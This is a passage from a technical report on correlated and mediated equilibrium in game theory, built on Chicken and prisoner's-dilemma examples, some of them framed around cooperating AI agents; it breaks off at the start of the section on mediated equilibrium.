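# Correlated and mediated equilibrium: what a trusted mediator adds to a strategic game

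## Games, threats and the powers a third party can have

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that helps the players of a game but cannot stop any of them from choosing their own actions. It has no stake in the outcome and follows a rule that it announces beforehand. In the weakest version, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, the mediator only recommends an action to each player privately. If everyone does best to follow the advice, the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz later introduced a mediator that can also play on behalf of players who give it the right to choose for them. The corresponding equilibrium is called a mediated equilibrium.

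Suppose two companies each run a software agent, and each agent holds data the other could use. Handing over the data lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2, so both gain from a swap, but each gains more by receiving data and giving none. The agents could solve this problem if each read the other's code before acting and handed over its data only to a program that would do the same. A stable pair of such programs is called a program equilibrium. However, the owners won't let the agents see each other's code.

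Such refusals are common. Chaki, Schallhart and Veith, in *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries*, describe industries such as car electronics, where a customer buys a finished program and the supplier usually keeps the source code secret because it is a major asset. They propose a kind of third party, a sealed server that inspects the source code and releases only a verdict on it. AI systems are often just as closed. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that outsiders may be able to query a deployed model without seeing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists mutual code reading among the ideas that are very promising in theory but had not yet been put to practical use.

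How much a neutral third party could help the two agents depends on what it is allowed to do and on what they could get without it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. Player $i$'s payoff is $u_i(a)$ when the players choose the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The players all choose at once, without seeing each other's choices.

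The data swap is a prisoner's dilemma. Let each agent start with 1, and write "cooperate" for handing the data over and "defect" for keeping it. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use the same numbers to test language models.

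Player 1 gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever player 2 does. Cooperating is therefore a dominated action. An action $a_i$ is dominated if some other action $b_i$ gives player $i$ a higher payoff whatever the others do: $u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) > u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$ for every $a_{-i}$, where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$. Avoiding dominated actions is close to a minimal requirement for rationality, and here it is enough to determine the outcome. Both players defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

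Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies $s$ from which no player gains by changing only their own, so $u_i(s) \ge u_i(s'_i, s_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and every alternative $s'_i$. The definition covers only deviations by one player at a time. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, count this as a basic weakness of the concept, since two defectors would both be better off if they could switch to cooperation together.

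### Chicken

Dominance does not settle every game. In Chicken two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. The payoffs below come from Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*:

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1 dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A driver does better by daring if the other yields (7 rather than 6) and by yielding if the other dares (2 rather than 0). The game therefore has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, each with one driver daring and the other yielding. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain 1 by daring.

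There is a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one's own actions, $s_i \in \Delta(A_i)$, where $A_i$ is the set of those actions. Each player draws separately and cares about the average payoff. Say player 2 dares with probability $p$. Then player 1 can expect:

- $6(1-p) + 2p = 6 - 4p$ from yielding
- $7(1-p) + 0p = 7 - 7p$ from daring

Player 1 is willing to randomise only if daring and yielding give the same expected payoff, which happens at $p = 1/3$. The game is symmetric, so in the mixed equilibrium both players dare with probability 1/3, and each has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. They both yield with probability 4/9 and crash with probability 1/9.

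Having three equilibria is a problem for players who cannot talk. If each driver expects the equilibrium they prefer, both dare and both get 0. Aumann raises a more general worry, which applies even when a game has only one equilibrium. A player has reason to play their part only if they expect the others to play theirs, and the others are in the same position. He concedes that this will sound circular to many people.

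### What the players could hope for, and what they can refuse

A third party might bring about outcomes that are not Nash equilibria, but the payoffs it can achieve are limited from above and below. The upper limit is that payoffs must be feasible. A feasible payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs in the table's cells, $v = \sum_a p(a)\,u(a)$, for some probability distribution $p$ over joint actions. The distribution need not be one that the players could produce by randomizing independently. In Chicken, for example, a single coin toss could decide who dares, so that each player expects 4.5 and they never crash. This is slightly worse than the mixed equilibrium, where the gains when both players yield more than offset the losses from crashes.

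The limit below comes from what a player can get by refusing to go along. The threat point is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who replies as well as possible:

$$t_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

With three or more players, $s_{-i}$ may be a joint lottery, so the others can coordinate their punishment. A payoff $v$ is individually rational if $v_i \ge t_i$ for every player $i$.

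In the prisoner's dilemma, player 2's harshest threat is to defect. Player 1's best reply is also to defect, so the threat point is 1. In Chicken, player 2's harshest threat is to dare for certain. Player 1's best reply is then to yield, which gives 2. If player 2 dares with probability $p$ instead, yielding gives player 1 $6 - 4p$, which is at least 2. The same argument applies to player 2, so both threat points are 2.

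Many payoffs are both feasible and individually rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, they fill a four-sided region with corners (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). The outcomes where only one player cooperates lie outside it, because the cooperator gets 0 and could guarantee 1 by defecting. In Chicken, the corners are (2, 2), (7, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 7), and (6, 6) is the payoff when both players yield.

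### Five powers

A third party could have any of five powers, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column shows how the rest of this report uses the word "mediation".

| Power | Can players still act alone? | Mediation? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend an action to each player in private | Yes | Yes |
| Collect private reports before recommending | Yes | Yes |
| Play for the players who delegate | Yes | Yes |
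| Promise payments | Yes | No |
| Enforce: forbid, fine or compel | No | No |

A mediator can recommend actions to the players. It draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each player only their own part. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, give an example with two companies that must each choose a format for their negotiating agents, either free-form language or structured messages. The companies get payoffs of 5 and 3 if both choose language, 3 and 5 if both choose structured messages, and −2 each if their choices differ. If they randomise separately in equilibrium, each has an expected payoff of only 11/12. If a mediator instead tosses a fair coin and recommends the same format to both, each has an expected payoff of 4, and neither has a reason to disobey because that would produce a mismatch.

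Advice cannot get rational players to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating is a dominated action, so a player advised to cooperate still does better by defecting.

Players often know things that the mediator doesn't, such as how much their own data are worth. The mediator can ask them for this information and base its recommendations on their answers, but players may then lie as well as disobey. If each player does best by reporting honestly and following the recommendation, given that the others do the same, the result is a communication equilibrium.

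**Playing for those who delegate.** A player who delegates gives the mediator the right to choose their action. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Mediators in position auctions*, name brokers and routers as simple examples of such mediators. When the players have no private information, the mediator's whole rule is a list of the joint actions $b_S$ it will take on behalf of each set $S$ of players who might delegate.

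The entries for incomplete sets matter most. An ordinary conditional contract takes effect only if everybody signs, but this mediator also acts when some players stay out, so it can threaten them without changing the payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player who stays out while the other delegates then faces a defector and gets at most 1, which is the threat point.

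The assumption that the mediator has no stake in the game is an idealisation. Ashlagi and colleagues treat the mediator as a business that wants to maximise its own profit, and they assume, without modelling it, that this profit is closely tied to serving the players well.

**Promising payments.** Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study a party that cannot change the rules or punish anyone, but can credibly promise money for particular outcomes. It needs to see which actions the players took, and the players need to believe that it will pay. The aim is to make every action except the desired one dominated, in the slightly weaker sense that the desired action is never worse and sometimes better. To bring about a joint action $z$, the party must in the end pay out at least

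$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i} \left( u_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - u_i(z) \right)$$

which is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating from $z$ alone. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma this comes to 1 + 1 = 2. One scheme that works is to promise a cooperator 1 if the other player cooperates too and 2 if the other defects. Cooperating then pays 3 against a cooperator, the same as defecting, and 2 against a defector, where defecting pays 1. Both cooperate, and the party hands over 2.

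The party can bring about a Nash equilibrium at no cost, because nobody gains by deviating from it. In Chicken, the party could promise player 1 a payment of 3 if both dare, and player 2 a payment of 2 if both yield. Daring is then always better for player 1 and yielding is always better for player 2, so player 1 dares, player 2 yields, and the party pays nothing.

The power to make payments doesn't obviously rank above delegation. A mediator that plays for delegating players can support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without spending anything, while the payer needs 2. But the payer makes cooperation worthwhile whatever the other player does, and doesn't need anyone to sign up. This section separates payments from mediation because payments change the game's payoffs and require a party with money to spend and usually an interest in the result. Usage varies, though. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz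 call the payer a mediator too, and Madmon and Tennenholtz extend the term to a platform that bans some of the players' options.

A third party with the power of **enforcing** can fine players. Unlike a promised reward, a fine can leave a player with less than the original table gives for the same joint action. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz remark that unlimited fines make the theory trivial, because a party that can impose them could make any outcome stable. They add that almost no real encounter between agents has such a party, and that results apply more readily to the real world when they assume less power.

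Enforcement can also raise the total payoff while making one player worse off. In another example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two companies choose AI models for bargaining over a contract, and the second may also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Without enforcement, each company gets 3.90. If the platform forbids the tool, the first gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85, so the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The second company loses 0.05 and would use the tool if the platform allowed it.

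## Theorems on a mediator that only recommends: correlated equilibrium

Suppose a mediator that can only recommend draws the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ with probability $p(a)$. Each player does best to obey if the others do, which makes $p$ a correlated equilibrium, when the following inequality holds for every player $i$, every action $a_i$ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative $b_i$:

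$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i})\big] \ge 0$$

In these obedience inequalities, $p(a_i, a_{-i})$ is the probability that player $i$ hears $a_i$ while the others hear $a_{-i}$. Dividing by the total probability of hearing $a_i$ gives the player's beliefs about what the others have heard. The left-hand side then becomes the expected gain from obeying rather than playing $b_i$.

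In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so a player's recommendation would carry no information about anyone else's. Every Nash equilibrium therefore satisfies the inequalities. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so it also has a correlated equilibrium.

Aumann's original 1974 paper had no explicit mediator. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, retell one of its examples, a game that contains the Chicken table above plus one more action for each player. A random device picks A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it picked A, and player 2 learns only whether it picked C. Player 1 dares if it picked A and yields otherwise, while player 2 dares if it picked C and yields otherwise. Each player's expected payoff is then 5, which is more than the 14/3 of the best Nash equilibrium, and neither can gain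 by acting differently.

A mediator can replace any such arrangement of signals by working out what each player would do after their signal and privately recommending that action. If an action is a player's best choice after each of several signals, it is still their best choice when they know only that one of those signals occurred. Studying private recommendations is therefore enough to find out which outcomes are possible.

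### The best advice in Chicken

In Chicken, the best a mediator can do for both drivers together is to draw from this distribution:

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Player 1 dares** | 1/4 | 0 |

A driver can hear either of two recommendations:

- **"Dare."** The other driver has certainly heard "yield". Daring pays 7 and yielding pays 6, so the driver obeys.
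- **"Yield."** The other driver has heard "yield" with probability 2/3 and "dare" with probability 1/3. Yielding pays $6 \cdot \tfrac23 + 2 \cdot \tfrac13 = 14/3$, and daring pays $7 \cdot \tfrac23 = 14/3$. The driver has no reason to disobey.

If both obey, each expects $\tfrac12 \cdot 6 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 7 = 5.25$, compared with about 4.67 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

To see that no symmetric distribution does better, let $y$ be the probability that both hear "yield", and $q$ the probability of each outcome where one driver dares alone. A driver who hears "yield" expects $(6y + 2q)/(y + q)$ from obeying and $7y/(y + q)$ from daring, so the driver obeys only if $y \le 2q$. Recommending a crash gives both drivers zero and relaxes no constraint, so the mediator never does it and $y = 1 - 2q$. Each driver then expects $6 - 3q$, which is highest at the smallest $q$ that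 satisfies $1 - 2q \le 2q$, namely 1/4. An asymmetric distribution can't raise the total either, because averaging it with its mirror image would give a symmetric correlated equilibrium with the same total.

The players still cannot each get 6, for the same reason. That payoff requires $y = 1$ and $q = 0$, which violates $y \le 2q$.

Forges and Ray give the general solution. Let a crash pay $a$, yielding to a darer $b$, mutual yielding $c$ and daring alone $d$, with $a < b < c < d$ and $b + d < 2c$. The best device gives each lone-dare outcome the probability

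$$q = \frac{d - c}{(b - a) + 2(d - c)}$$

The difference $d - c$ is the gain from daring against someone who yields, and $b - a$ is the loss from daring against someone who dares. With the numbers here, $q = 1/(2 + 2) = 1/4$. When a crash is worse, the mediator can recommend mutual yielding more often.

When the device gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25, a driver who hears "yield" is indifferent between yielding and disobeying. A cautious mediator would raise $q$ slightly. At $q = 0.26$, both recommendations are strictly worth following, and each driver's expected payoff is still 5.22.

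### Why the advice must be private

The advice to yield works because the driver who hears it can't rule out that the other is about to dare. If the mediator announced both recommendations publicly, each driver would dare on hearing "yield, yield". Players will follow a public announcement only if it names a Nash equilibrium of the game. Public devices can therefore only average over Nash equilibria, as a coin toss does. In Chicken this limits the drivers' total to 28/3, or about 9.33, whereas private advice achieves 10.5.

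The mediator therefore has to keep its draw secret at least until everyone has moved. The drivers must also be unable to prove to each other what they heard. A driver who heard "yield" and learned that the other had heard the same would disobey to get the 7.

### Dominated actions

The obedience inequalities also prove that advice cannot help in the prisoner's dilemma, because no correlated equilibrium recommends a strictly dominated action. Suppose $b_i$ strictly dominates $a_i$. Every bracket in the obedience inequality for this pair is then negative. The probabilities multiplying the brackets are nonnegative, so the sum can reach zero only if every probability is zero, which means the mediator never recommends $a_i$. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008), in *On the Value of Correlation*, state this as a lemma and extend it to weakly dominated actions. The mediator never recommends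 a weakly dominated action together with a joint action of the others against which the dominating action is strictly better.

Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium of the data swap, and this remains true for any payoffs that keep defection dominant. In Aumann's version, a lone defector gets 6 instead of 3. Tossing a coin to decide who defects would then give each player 3 on average, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation, but the player chosen to cooperate would still defect.

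### Rational players with a common prior

Aumann showed in 1987 that correlated equilibrium also describes what rational players do without a mediator, provided that their beliefs are consistent with one another in a particular way.

Aumann's model has a finite set of states of the world. A state specifies everything that any player might be unsure about, including what each player does. Player $i$'s information divides the states into cells, and $i$ knows only which cell contains the true state. Each player knows their own action, so it is the same throughout each of their cells. Aumann assumes that at every state each player chooses an action that maximises their expected payoff given their information, and that all players start from the same probability distribution over states, called the common prior.

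By rationality, in any cell where $i$ plays $a_i$, that action does at least as well on average as any alternative $b_i$. Multiplying this comparison by the probability of the cell and adding up over all cells where $i$ plays $a_i$ gives the obedience inequality for $a_i$ and $b_i$, applied to the distribution of the players' actions. That distribution is therefore a correlated equilibrium. Conversely, any correlated equilibrium arises in this way if we take the states to be the mediator's possible draws.

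Each player in this model picks a definite action without having to randomize, and the probabilities express the other players' uncertainty about that action. The model also resolves Aumann's worry that Nash equilibrium rests on circular reasoning, because its players need not know what anyone else is doing.

Aumann's argument depends heavily on the common prior. Without it, the argument yields only a *subjective* correlated equilibrium, where each player evaluates the device with their own probabilities, and almost any outcome is possible. Aumann gives a zero-sum example, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The sensible outcome is a payment of 1 from player 2 to player 1, but with different priors there is a subjective correlated equilibrium in which both players expect to win 3. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, reach a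 similarly permissive concept by assuming only that the players' rationality is common knowledge.

Aumann defends the common prior assumption by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Many would find this argument too strong for people in general. The assumption is easier to accept for a mediator's draw, because the mediator announces $p$, and players who believe the announcement have a common prior about the advice.

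Another argument for correlated equilibrium starts from how advice should behave across games. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) requires that a rule for giving advice never recommend a dominated action and that it treat duplicates of an action as interchangeable. It also requires that advice acceptable in each of two games with the same actions remain acceptable when the players don't know which of the two they are playing. Correlated equilibrium is the only rule that satisfies these requirements together with technical conditions such as continuity.

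### How much advice is worth

For games without negative payoffs, Ashlagi and colleagues measure the benefit with two ratios. The *mediation value* is the highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium divided by the highest in any Nash equilibrium. The *enforcement value* is the highest total in the payoff table divided by the highest in any correlated equilibrium, so it measures what players still lose because the mediator cannot compel them. In Chicken, the mediation value is 10.5 divided by 28/3, or 9/8, and the enforcement value is 12/10.5, or 8/7.

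With two players and two actions each, the mediation value cannot exceed 4/3. Versions of Chicken come arbitrarily close to this bound. Suppose that if one driver dares and the other yields, the first gets $x$ and the second gets 1. If both yield, each gets $x - 1$, and if they crash, both get 0. The best Nash equilibrium has a total of $x + 1$. A mediator that puts probability 1/3 on each outcome except the crash achieves an expected total of $4x/3$. For $x = 100$, this is about 133, compared with 101 for the best Nash equilibrium.

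The limit disappears as soon as the game grows. If one of two players has a third action, or if there are three players with two actions each, the mediation value can be infinite. This is the three-player game that Ashlagi and colleagues use, with payoffs in the order of players 1, 2 and 3:

| | $b_1, c_1$ | $b_2, c_1$ | $b_1, c_2$ | $b_2, c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$a_1$** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
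| **$a_2$** | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |

Every Nash equilibrium gives all three players a payoff of 0. A mediator can do better by tossing two fair coins. One determines whether players 2 and 3 are told $b_2, c_1$ or $b_1, c_2$, and the other determines what player 1 is told. Players 2 and 3 can each infer the other's advice from their own, but they don't know what player 1 will do. Player 1 doesn't know which pair the others are playing, and is indifferent between $a_1$ and $a_2$. All three follow the advice, and their expected payoffs are 3, 1 and 0.25. Independent randomisation cannot coordinate players 2 and 3 this closely while keeping player 1 uninformed.

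These are worst cases over all possible games, and in many familiar games the gain is small or zero. Forges and Ray list several classes where correlation cannot improve on Nash equilibrium, including two-player zero-sum games and a standard model of firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Ashlagi and colleagues also study congestion games, where each player picks a facility and their payoff depends on how many others picked it. With two facilities whose payoffs fall linearly as more players use them, the mediation value is at most about 1.618 for any number of players. The largest value they found in an example was 9/8.

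Both ratios are for a mediator who picks the best correlated equilibrium. *The Price of Mediation* (2014) instead compares the worst correlated equilibrium with the worst Nash equilibrium, because mediators may be inept or self-interested. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the worst advice that players would still follow leads to an outcome at least as bad as the worst Nash equilibrium.

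### Finding correlated equilibria by computation and by learning

The obedience inequalities and the expected total payoff are both linear in the probabilities $p(a)$, so finding the best correlated equilibrium is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. For Chicken, the program has four unknowns, which must be non-negative and sum to 1, and four obedience inequalities. Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomise independently, so $p(a)$ must be a product of separate probabilities and the problem is no longer linear. With many players the table of joint actions becomes huge, but Ashlagi and colleagues point out that efficient algorithms exist even for games described compactly rather than by the full table.

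The players don't need to solve anything if they play the same game repeatedly and learn from experience. Suppose that after $T$ rounds player $i$ looks back at every round in which they played $a_i$, and asks how much more they would have earned by playing $b_i$ in those rounds instead. Averaged over all $T$ rounds, this regret is

$$R_i(a_i, b_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \hat p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\big]$$

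where $\hat p$ is the frequency with which each joint action has occurred. This is the left-hand side of the obedience inequality with its sign reversed. If no player has positive regret for any pair of actions, the record of play is itself a correlated equilibrium.

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, give a rule that drives these regrets to zero. A player tends to repeat their last action but switches to an alternative with probability proportional to their regret for not having used it. If everyone follows the rule, the frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. They obtain a similar result in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* for players who know only their own actions and the payoffs they have received, and don't know how many others are playing.

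Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, start from forecasts instead. Each player predicts the other's next move and plays a best reply to the prediction. The forecasts are calibrated, meaning, for example, that the other player dares in about 30% of the rounds with a forecast of "30% dare". Any action a player uses is therefore a best reply to the other's average play in the rounds where the player used it. This is the obedience condition, so play again leads to correlated equilibria.

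Players who learn in this way don't need a mediator if any correlated equilibrium is acceptable, but a mediator is still useful for picking a good one. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem guarantees convergence to the set of correlated equilibria, which in Chicken includes the Nash equilibria as well as the 5.25 device. Foster and Vohra show that every correlated equilibrium is the limit of some calibrated learning rule, so calibration alone doesn't select among them.

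The type of regret also matters, because many learning algorithms only ensure that a player would not have done better by playing one fixed action throughout. Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that people often credit such algorithms with reaching correlated equilibria, when they reach only *coarse* correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player prefers following the device to committing to a fixed action before hearing any advice, but might want to disobey after hearing it. The two concepts coincide in games where every player has two actions.

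They come apart in this game, which Forges and Ray take from earlier work by Moulin and Vial:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Centre** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Eliminating dominated actions step by step leaves only Top and Left, so the unique correlated equilibrium gives each player 3. A device that picks each cell on the diagonal from top left to bottom right with probability 1/3 would give each player an expected payoff of 4. It fails if it only recommends actions, because a player 1 who is told to play Bottom knows that player 2 will play Right, and Top then gives 4 instead of 2. But suppose each player must decide beforehand whether to let the device choose for them. If the other player accepts, accepting gives an expected payoff of 4, while the best fixed action gives only 8/3, so both accept. The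 gain comes from the players' power to bind themselves to the device, which goes beyond recommendation and is close to delegation.

### When players have private information

Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges developed communication equilibrium in 1986, for mediators that collect private reports before they recommend. Let $t_i$ be player $i$'s private information, or type, let $\pi$ give the probabilities of the others' types, and let $\mu(a \mid t)$ be the probability that the mediator recommends $a$ after the reports $t$. The rule $\mu$ is a communication equilibrium if no player gains by combining any false report $r_i$ with any plan $\delta_i$ for reacting to the advice:

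$$\sum_{t_{-i}} \pi(t_{-i} \mid t_i) \sum_a \mu(a \mid t)\, u_i(a, t) \;\ge\; \sum_{t_{-i}} \pi(t_{-i} \mid t_i) \sum_a \mu(a \mid r_i, t_{-i})\, u_i(\delta_i(a_i), a_{-i}, t)$$

Checking honesty and obedience separately would not be enough, because a lie may pay only when the player also intends to disobey.

A small example shows what such a mediator can add. Player 1 knows whether a data set is clean or faulty, and both are equally likely. Player 2 decides how to use it:

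| | Use fully | Use with checks | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Faulty** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

Suppose player 1 sends player 2 a message about whether the data is clean or faulty. If player 2 believed it, they would use clean data fully and discard faulty data. But then player 1 would say that faulty data was clean, to get 1 instead of 0. In every equilibrium, player 2 ignores the message and uses the data with checks.

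A mediator can improve on this by adding noise. If player 1 reports clean data, it recommends full use or use with checks, each with probability 1/2. If player 1 reports faulty data, it always recommends use with checks. An owner of faulty data gets 2 by being honest and 1.5 by lying, while an owner of clean data gets 2 by being honest and 1 by lying. When player 2 hears "use with checks", the data are clean with probability 1/3, so checking and discarding each give player 2 a payoff of 2, and full use gives 1. Player 2 therefore obeys. Player 1's average payoff rises from 1.5 to 2, and player 2's from 2 to 2.25. Because the mediator sometimes recommends checks for clean data too, the recommendation doesn't reveal that data are faulty, which makes honesty worthwhile for owners of faulty data. In some games the players can get the same effect from longer conversations.

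A mediator could use more complicated systems of messages, but by the *revelation principle* these achieve no additional equilibrium outcomes in a game played in one round. Given any message system and any equilibrium of it, the mediator can ask the players for their types, work out which messages they would have sent and which actions they would then have taken, and recommend those actions. No player gains by lying, disobeying or both, because an equivalent deviation was available in the original system and did not benefit the player there.

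In games with several stages, the timing of the advice matters. In an example by Myerson that Forges and Ray discuss, player 1 first chooses between "out", which gives both players 3, and "in". After "in", they play a game where they get 7 and 2, or 2 and 7, if they coordinate, and nothing otherwise. If the mediator must give all its advice before the start, player 2 can never expect more than 3, because player 1 won't choose "in" to get 2. If the mediator can toss a coin after player 1 has chosen "in", each player can expect 4.5.

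Forges and Ray explain that the revelation principle still holds in this setting if players report new information and receive advice at every stage, and if the solution concept is Nash equilibrium. However, Nash equilibrium does not restrict what players do after events that should never occur in equilibrium, so it allows threats that nobody would carry out. Sequential equilibrium requires sensible behaviour after those events too. Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky showed in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (2021) that the principle fails in general for sequential equilibrium, because some outcomes require richer messages than reports and recommendations.

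### Large games

Communication equilibrium also requires the mediator and the players to agree on the probabilities of everyone's types. Kearns, Pai and colleagues remove this requirement for large games in *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015). A game is large in their sense if one player's action has little effect on anyone else's payoff, as when one driver among thousands chooses a route.

Their mediator collects reports, computes an equilibrium of the game they describe and recommends its actions, adding enough noise that no single report has much influence on the advice to the *other* players. The mediator must satisfy joint differential privacy, which means that changing one player's report changes the probability of any set of recommendations to the others by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small error term. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player can gain only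 about $\varepsilon$ by lying to steer the others. The player's own recommendation still depends on their report, but it is nearly the best reply for the type they reported, so a player who tells the truth gets nearly the best available action.

What the mediator can achieve depends on whether it can check the players' reports. If players may stay out but cannot lie once they take part, the method works in any large game where each player's payoff depends on their own type and not on other players' types. Kearns and colleagues also prove the result for congestion games in which players can lie. In both cases, honesty and obedience are only approximately optimal, so a player might still deviate for a very small gain.

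### Other responses to the same advice

The results so far show that obedience is *an* equilibrium, but the same device can have others. If everyone else ignores the mediator, a player learns nothing from its advice about what the others will do, and may as well ignore it too. Every Nash equilibrium of the original game therefore remains an equilibrium whatever device the mediator uses, which Whitmeyer (2026) states as a lemma in *What it is to Obey*. In Chicken with the 5.25 device, the drivers can still settle on the equilibrium where player 1 always dares and player 2 always yields.

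The players may also misuse the advice. Whitmeyer takes a variant of Chicken from earlier work by Indrajit Ray, in which a crash gives each player 4/3, mutual yielding gives each 5, and a lone darer gets 7 while the other player gets 2. The mediator recommends a crash with probability 1/8 and each lone-dare outcome with probability 7/16. Obeying is a strict equilibrium, since each player would lose by deviating, but so is doing the opposite of what one hears. If both players do the opposite, one who hears "dare" expects the other to dare with probability 7/9, which makes yielding better, and one who hears "yield" knows that the other will yield, which makes daring better. Each player then gets about 4.56 on average, compared with 4.10 from obeying. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which of the two they will play.

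Players may not choose the equilibrium that a device's designer prefers. Whitmeyer asks when the designer can still consider only plain recommendations. If the players have no uncertainty about the game itself, a designer who judges a device by its worst equilibrium loses nothing from this restriction. No device can raise the worst case above the worst Nash equilibrium, and recommending that equilibrium already achieves it. A designer who judges a device by its best equilibrium also loses nothing. For some attitudes between these two, a device with richer signals is strictly better.

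When there is uncertainty about the game, plain recommendations are guaranteed to suffice only if the designer assumes that the agents will play the best equilibrium. In Whitmeyer's example, the designer wants each of two agents to take a particular target action. A random draw makes one agent the leader, who prefers to hit their target whatever the other does. The other is the follower, who prefers to hit their own target if the leader hits theirs and to miss it if the leader misses. If the mediator tells the agents only their targets, neither knows their role, and each does better on average by doing as the other does. Both hitting their targets is then an equilibrium, but so is both missing. If the mediator also announces the roles, the only equilibrium is for both to hit their targets.

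### When the mediator is unsure of the payoffs

The obedience inequalities also assume that the mediator knows the players' payoffs. The best correlated equilibrium typically makes some of these inequalities hold with equality, as with "yield" in the 5.25 device, so a small error about payoffs can make a player disobey. Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*, instead require each inequality to hold with a chosen probability $\alpha$. They assume that the mediator's estimate of player $i$'s gain from deviating has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Each inequality then needs a safety margin of $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\sigma_i$ times the probability of the recommendation, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts $\alpha$ into a number of standard deviations. The problem remains a linear program.

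In Chicken with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the condition for "yield" becomes $(1 - 2q) - 2q + 0.64(1 - q) \le 0$. The mediator must raise $q$ from 0.25 to about 0.35, which lowers each driver's expected payoff from 5.25 to 4.94. This is still higher than the expected payoff in the mixed Nash equilibrium, but the safety margin removes over half of the mediator's advantage.

Im and colleagues tested the method in a simulation in which three queues of aircraft compete for two landing sites. Each queue decides which sites to occupy, and delays grow when several choose the same one. Ordinary correlated-equilibrium advice, which ignores the uncertainty, often gave some queue a reason to deviate. With the safety margins, deviations became rarer as $\alpha$ rose, and actual delays were 30–35% lower at intermediate values of $\alpha$. Delays rose again at very high values, because the loss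 from leaving the mediator so few distributions to choose from outweighed the benefit of fewer deviations.

The mediator can also try to learn more about the players. Im and colleagues scored each inequality by multiplying the size of the uncertainty, the probability of the recommendation and the amount by which relaxing the inequality would improve the result. Removing the uncertainty from the five highest-scoring inequalities lowered the planned cost by up to about 4.5%. This worked better than choosing by the size of the uncertainty alone, since a mediator gains little from learning more about a player who was already sure to obey.

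## Theorems on a mediator that plays for those who delegate: mediated equilibrium

A mediator that only recommends leaves the final choice with the players, so it cannot get both drivers in Chicken to yield every time, or get the two agents in the data swap to cooperate. In work published in 2006 and 2009, Monderer and Tennenholtz also let the mediator play for any player who asks it to.

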